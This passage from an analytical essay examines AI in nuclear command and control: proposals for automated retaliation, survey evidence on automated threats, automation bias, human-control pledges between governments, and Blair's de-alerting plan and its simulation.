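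Lowther and McGiffin's system would also lack the feature that makes Yarynich's defence of Perimeter plausible. Perimeter waits for a nuclear explosion. They say their system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that such a system might launch before anything had exploded. It would automate launch on warning, which, according to Yarynich, Perimeter was meant to make unnecessary.

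Field's reply relies on Petrov and automation bias. He describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automatic report of an engine fire without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. Field also interviewed Michael Horowitz, who pointed out that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers would have to train a warning system entirely on simulated data. Horowitz thought the United States could tolerate some loss of warning time because its second-strike force is secure. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike only comes after a first one, but an AI that launches on warning doesn't stop the first strike either once the missiles are in the air. It has to deter the attack, and by enough to outweigh the risk of starting a war by mistake.

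O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, questions whether warning time is shrinking much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so it would give the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not the command centre in Nebraska. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien does not address the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile, which best supports Lowther and McGiffin's case, although they describe such weapons as still in development.

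O'Brien adds that the system's data would be worst when it mattered most, because an enemy would feed false information to the sensors before a war and attack the sensors and their links once it began. A Go program, by contrast, always has the correct position of every piece. O'Brien would use AI to sort intelligence for human analysts. In 1962, for example, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a port with a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. He prefers mobile command posts, backup links, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight for command itself. These measures are similar to Blair's remedy but cheaper, and they would lengthen decision time without giving any decisions to a machine.

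### Do automated threats coerce better?

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate. A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited prize may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a study they circulated in 2025 and published in a journal in January 2026.

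British respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO response. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Members of the public read one of the two explicit threats, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

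| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

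In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. That survey stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence in 2024, and the automated threat's effect on support for defying Russia was no longer significant.

The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. The study did not test either explanation. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. On a seven-point scale of support for defying Russia, automation changed the MPs' support by 0.18 points, while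 making the nuclear threat explicit instead of vague changed it by 0.39.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest", which seems right, and they do not recommend that anyone build such a system. The effect could well be smaller in a real crisis, because respondents in the survey learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the system was on. Proving this to an enemy is the hardest part of making the threat. Showing the enemy the code might reveal a weakness, and a real government would be tempted to claim the advantage of automation while secretly keeping a person in charge.

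## How well do Blair's Cold War cases fit AI?

Blair studied computers that followed rules engineers had written in advance. Most current interest in military AI is in machine learning, where a program learns patterns from examples. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that rule-based systems are reliable in predictable settings, such as an airliner's autopilot, but often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee. Machine learning has its own weaknesses. An adversary can craft data that a neural network, the kind of program behind most recent progress, will misread with high confidence, or tamper with the training examples so that the program learns the wrong thing.

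A warning program would also have to train on simulated attacks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks this makes a hidden flaw more likely. He also doubts that such a program will ever be as reliable and easy to explain as a calculator.

Blair's cases are still relevant despite these differences. The engineers who built the Soviet warning satellites had never seen a nuclear attack either, and sunlight on clouds apparently set off a false alarm in 1983. Petrov didn't need to know how the satellites had gone wrong, but he did need other evidence and enough time to consider it, as would an officer working with AI.

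Machine learning may make the problem worse in two ways. First, engineers traced the alarm of June 1980 to one chip, but a neural network's mistake may not come from a single part they can find and replace. Second, the Cold War alarms were accidents, but an enemy, or a third country that wanted two others to fight, could try to trick an AI system into a false warning during a crisis.

### Can people still disagree with the machine?

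Ford (2026), who led the US State Department's arms control work in 2020, thinks governments are unlikely to let a machine fire nuclear weapons, but expects AI to play a growing part in decision support. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes Ford's worry that overwhelmed people could rely so heavily on AI's advice that they in effect hand over the decision.

Good evidence shows that this can happen, though none of it comes from nuclear command. Horowitz describes experiments from 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. People doing a monitoring task without help did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right. The Patriot crews of 2003 made a similar mistake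 when they trusted the system's misidentification of friendly aircraft.

More recent examples come from the selection of bombing targets. Ford cites press reports that Israeli officers using a program called Lavender sometimes approved its targets as a "rubber stamp". An operator using the American system Maven could reportedly approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford says he cannot judge these reports from the outside, and that both systems may simply have made people better at the job. The speed limits how much checking the operators could have done, though it doesn't by itself show that they had stopped thinking.

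People sometimes trust machines too little. Almost a decade ago, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from piloted aircraft to support from drones, even if the two had identical capabilities. Horowitz therefore expects people to overrate a new technology at first, underrate it after disappointments, and eventually learn what it can do. In a 2024 study, he and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew only a little about AI were more prone to automation bias, so he recommends training for warning officers and leaders.

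Training should help, but it is unusually hard to learn how far to trust a nuclear warning system. A doctor who uses AI to read scans soon finds out about some of its mistakes. A warning officer may never see a serious false alarm in a whole career, and nobody has seen a real attack. Years of quiet shifts would build confidence in the system without testing it in the situation that matters most. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new, and Horowitz accepts that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning.

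### Could AI give a leader more time?

AI might also reduce the danger Blair described. Horowitz argues that if software recognised a launch sooner, a leader would have more time to think and feel less pressure to act on a false warning. Algorithms might also prevent some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make.

However, the time AI could save is small. In the earlier example of a missile from a nearby submarine, assessment and briefing took four minutes, which left the president six to decide. Even if AI made both steps instantaneous, the president would have ten minutes, which would be a real improvement but far short of the days or weeks Blair wanted.

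Ford sees a different benefit. A president under attack can choose only from a limited menu of prepared strikes, and staff have little time to change them. AI might let the president ask to spare certain targets and quickly see the likely civilian deaths. This would make the president less dependent on the "prepared script" that Blair complained about. But it wouldn't help the president work out whether the warning was true, and considering more options would use up some of the same few minutes.

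Better software could also reduce false alarms. In the earlier illustration, one warning from a sensor with a 1% false-alarm rate meant a 9% chance of a real attack. If AI cut that rate to 0.1%, one warning would mean a chance of about 50%. Leaders would have good reason to take each warning more seriously, although about half the warnings would still be false.

This benefit could disappear if one program interpreted several sensors. In the same illustration, two independent warnings raised the chance of a real attack to 91%. If half of each sensor's false alarms instead came from a flaw in shared software that made both sensors report an attack together, two warnings would mean a chance of only about 16%. An officer who saw only a single score might not realise that the warnings were not independent. In 1979, officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly.

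Combining sensors need not have this effect. A good program could show that the radars had detected nothing, and designers could use separate software for each sensor and keep the original readings available. Choices like these determine whether AI makes a second warning more or less informative.

Nobody can yet measure whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Governments keep their warning systems secret, and Horowitz considers the use of AI in nuclear forces too new for a judgement based on evidence. The Cold War record isn't a good baseline either. No false warning led to a launch, but few were serious. If each of NORAD's six false warnings between 1978 and 1980 had carried a 39% chance of causing a launch, the chance that none would do so would still have been about one in twenty. The real danger was surely much lower, because officers caught the errors early, but we can't work out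 how much lower from the absence of a launch.

### What would push a government to take the risk?

Building on an argument he made with colleagues in 2019, Horowitz expects a state's choices about AI to depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike force. He suggests that American confidence may be why senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to use it. Horowitz cites Blair's 1993 book in four footnotes, on subjects including Perimeter and the chance that safeguards fail, but he does not cite it for this argument.

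Blair's work suggests that confidence in the weapons is not enough. The United States has kept the option of launching on warning even though its submarines could fire later, and Blair blamed this partly on weak command links. Horowitz's argument is consistent with this if confidence in a second strike includes confidence that someone will be alive and able to order it. Horowitz does say that a military afraid of losing its leaders might be more willing to automate its early warning. The distinction matters in practice because building more submarines would not fix a government's weak command links.

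AI could weaken that confidence from outside the nuclear command system. It might help an enemy track submarines or, as Geist and Lohn warned, mobile missiles. Horowitz doubts this will soon make a disarming strike possible. A mobile launcher can move before a weapon reaches it, and submarines are hard to follow with small underwater drones. Horowitz also thinks faster conventional warfare could push leaders towards launch on warning or giving commanders launch authority in advance.

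Ford considers conventional war the greater danger. An AI system that picked targets to win a conventional battle might choose command posts that also controlled nuclear weapons. The other side could then fear losing its ability to retaliate, or wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. Blair's argument about weak command links applies directly to this case, even if AI plays no part in the decision to launch.

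Horowitz adds that authoritarian leaders often distrust their own officers and may want fewer people between themselves and the weapons, a motive that has little to do with an enemy attack. Such a leader could see an officer like Petrov who uses his own judgement as a reason to automate.

### Promises to keep humans in control

There is a strong case that governments will keep launch decisions for themselves. Horowitz points out that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that military organisations want weapons that work and that they can control. Ford counts Perimeter as an exception, calling it a "killer nuclear robot". But Perimeter supports his general view better than he thinks if officers still had to fire its command rockets, as several accounts say.

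Ford makes an exception of his own for a full-scale nuclear war that has already started. The aim would then be to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible, and he sees some logic in letting AI do this without human approval. He compares it to a warship's defensive gun, which sailors can set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. The comparison is weak because the gun shoots at missiles over the sea, while an AI system in a nuclear war would choose targets in another country. A false warning could also convince leaders that such a war had begun.

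Ford calls the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons "low-hanging fruit", since neither government much wanted to do otherwise. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar statement in 2022. Horowitz lists these three countries and China, but not Russia, as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

China and the United States returned to the subject in 2026. Xi called for AI safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In its account of the talks, China said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved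 in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

That statement covers much more than nuclear launch, but it is so vague that a person who approves a target every 45 seconds counts as "involved". Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania paper from November, says governments have disavowed AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

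The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review went further in one respect, promising a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" should cover warning and advice, where AI is most likely to be used. But a government could keep this promise and still leave the president with six minutes to decide.

### Blair's alternative: remove the deadline

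Blair wanted to make a quick launch impossible, so that a mistaken warning would not force a quick decision. In his 2008 chapter, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, he set out four steps, each of which would delay a launch longer than the one before.

| Change | When it could happen | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove prompt launch from the war plans and stop aiming the missiles | At once | Hours to restore targets, days to restore procedures |
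| Turn a safety switch in each Minuteman silo, and send submarines to sea without certain launch electronics | At once | About 24 hours |
| Take warheads off missiles and store them in nearby silos or submarine tubes | In 1 to 3 years | Days to weeks |
| Move warheads to depots on land | In 4 to 6 years | Weeks to months |

He was most cautious about the last step. If each country kept its warheads in a few depots, an enemy that had secretly kept a handful of weapons ready could destroy almost all of a rival's stored warheads. Inspectors would therefore have to account for every warhead, and other nuclear states would have to take part.

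Critics feared that de-alerting would make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides had taken their missiles off alert, each might rush to ready them first, and the faster side might attack before the other finished. The Obama administration gave this reason for rejecting de-alerting in its 2010 nuclear review. Blair replied that the existing forces had the same problem. Only about a third of each arsenal was on alert, so both sides already planned to ready many more weapons in a crisis.

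Blair tested the objection with four co-authors, including two retired Russian generals and Yarynich, his old opponent over Perimeter. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) divided each country's weapons into two groups. The first consisted of single-warhead silo missiles, equal in number on both sides, that crews could make ready within hours. The second included submarines and mobile missiles that would take days or weeks to make ready.

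In the basic scenario, the attacker secretly readies its first group and fires one missile at each of the victim's silos. The victim then fires every missile that survives at the attacker's cities. The chance that a silo survives is:

P(survive) = 1 − r × (1 − 0.5^((L/C)²))

Here r is the reliability of the attacking missile, L is the distance within which its warhead would destroy the silo, and C is the radius within which half of such warheads land. The researchers drew the values at random from ranges in public sources and ran each scenario 100 times. On average, an American silo had a 52% chance of surviving and a Russian silo 18%, mainly because American missiles were more accurate.

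| Silo missiles on each side | Russian missiles left, average (range) | American missiles left, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 (0–4) | 5.3 (1–10) |
| 100 | 18.1 (6–31) | 54.0 (17–82) |
| 500 | 90.9 (46–141) | 260.3 (138–360) |

Blair and colleagues assumed that the threat of losing ten cities would deter any rational attacker, so about 100 missiles on each side would be enough. An attacker would also use one missile on each silo and destroy fewer missiles than it used. They concluded that neither side would gain by secretly getting its missiles ready first. With only ten missiles each, however, the United States would have a 14% chance of destroying all ten Russian missiles.

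The result depends heavily on the ten-city assumption. *Smaller and Safer* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2010), an early summary of the work, acknowledged that the planners of the New START treaty had wanted enough weapons to hit 150 to 300 urban targets. One hundred silo missiles would fall far short of that. The result also depends on missile defence. When 150 Russian silo missiles with five decoys each faced 100 American interceptors, an average of about 11 warheads got through. Without decoys, only about four did. Even with decoys, the defence stopped every warhead in two of the 100 simulation runs.

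The study also leaves out Blair's worry about command links. In its model, every surviving missile fires back, as though the launch order always arrives. De-alerting therefore also needs stronger command links, as Blair recognised in his 2008 chapter.

AI-assisted tracking would do less damage to this plan than greater accuracy would, because the first group sits in silos whose positions everyone already knows. Even against perfectly accurate missiles, about 15 of 100 silos should survive, because 10 to 20% of the attacking missiles in the model fail. This holds only if the attacker uses one warhead for each silo, which the proposed limits on the first group are meant to ensure.

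Even if a simulation shows that a race to re-alert would bring no advantage, frightened leaders might not realize this in time. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time*, argued that de-alerting could force leaders to take provocative steps earlier in a crisis than they otherwise would. He accepted Blair's point that weak command links encourage launch on warning, and proposed strengthening them so that leaders could risk waiting. He wanted to keep the ability to launch on warning because it might still deter an attack.

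Ford's proposal would be easier to adopt because it requires no agreement with an enemy and no inspections. But a president could still launch within minutes on a false warning, from AI or anything else, and the plans and drills Blair described would still create pressure to do so. De-alerting would remove that option, but it requires more cooperation than the nuclear powers now show. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Perry World House doubts that arms control between two superpowers can be adapted to three. Blair and colleagues modelled only the United States and Russia, and left open whether their plan would be stable with more countries.
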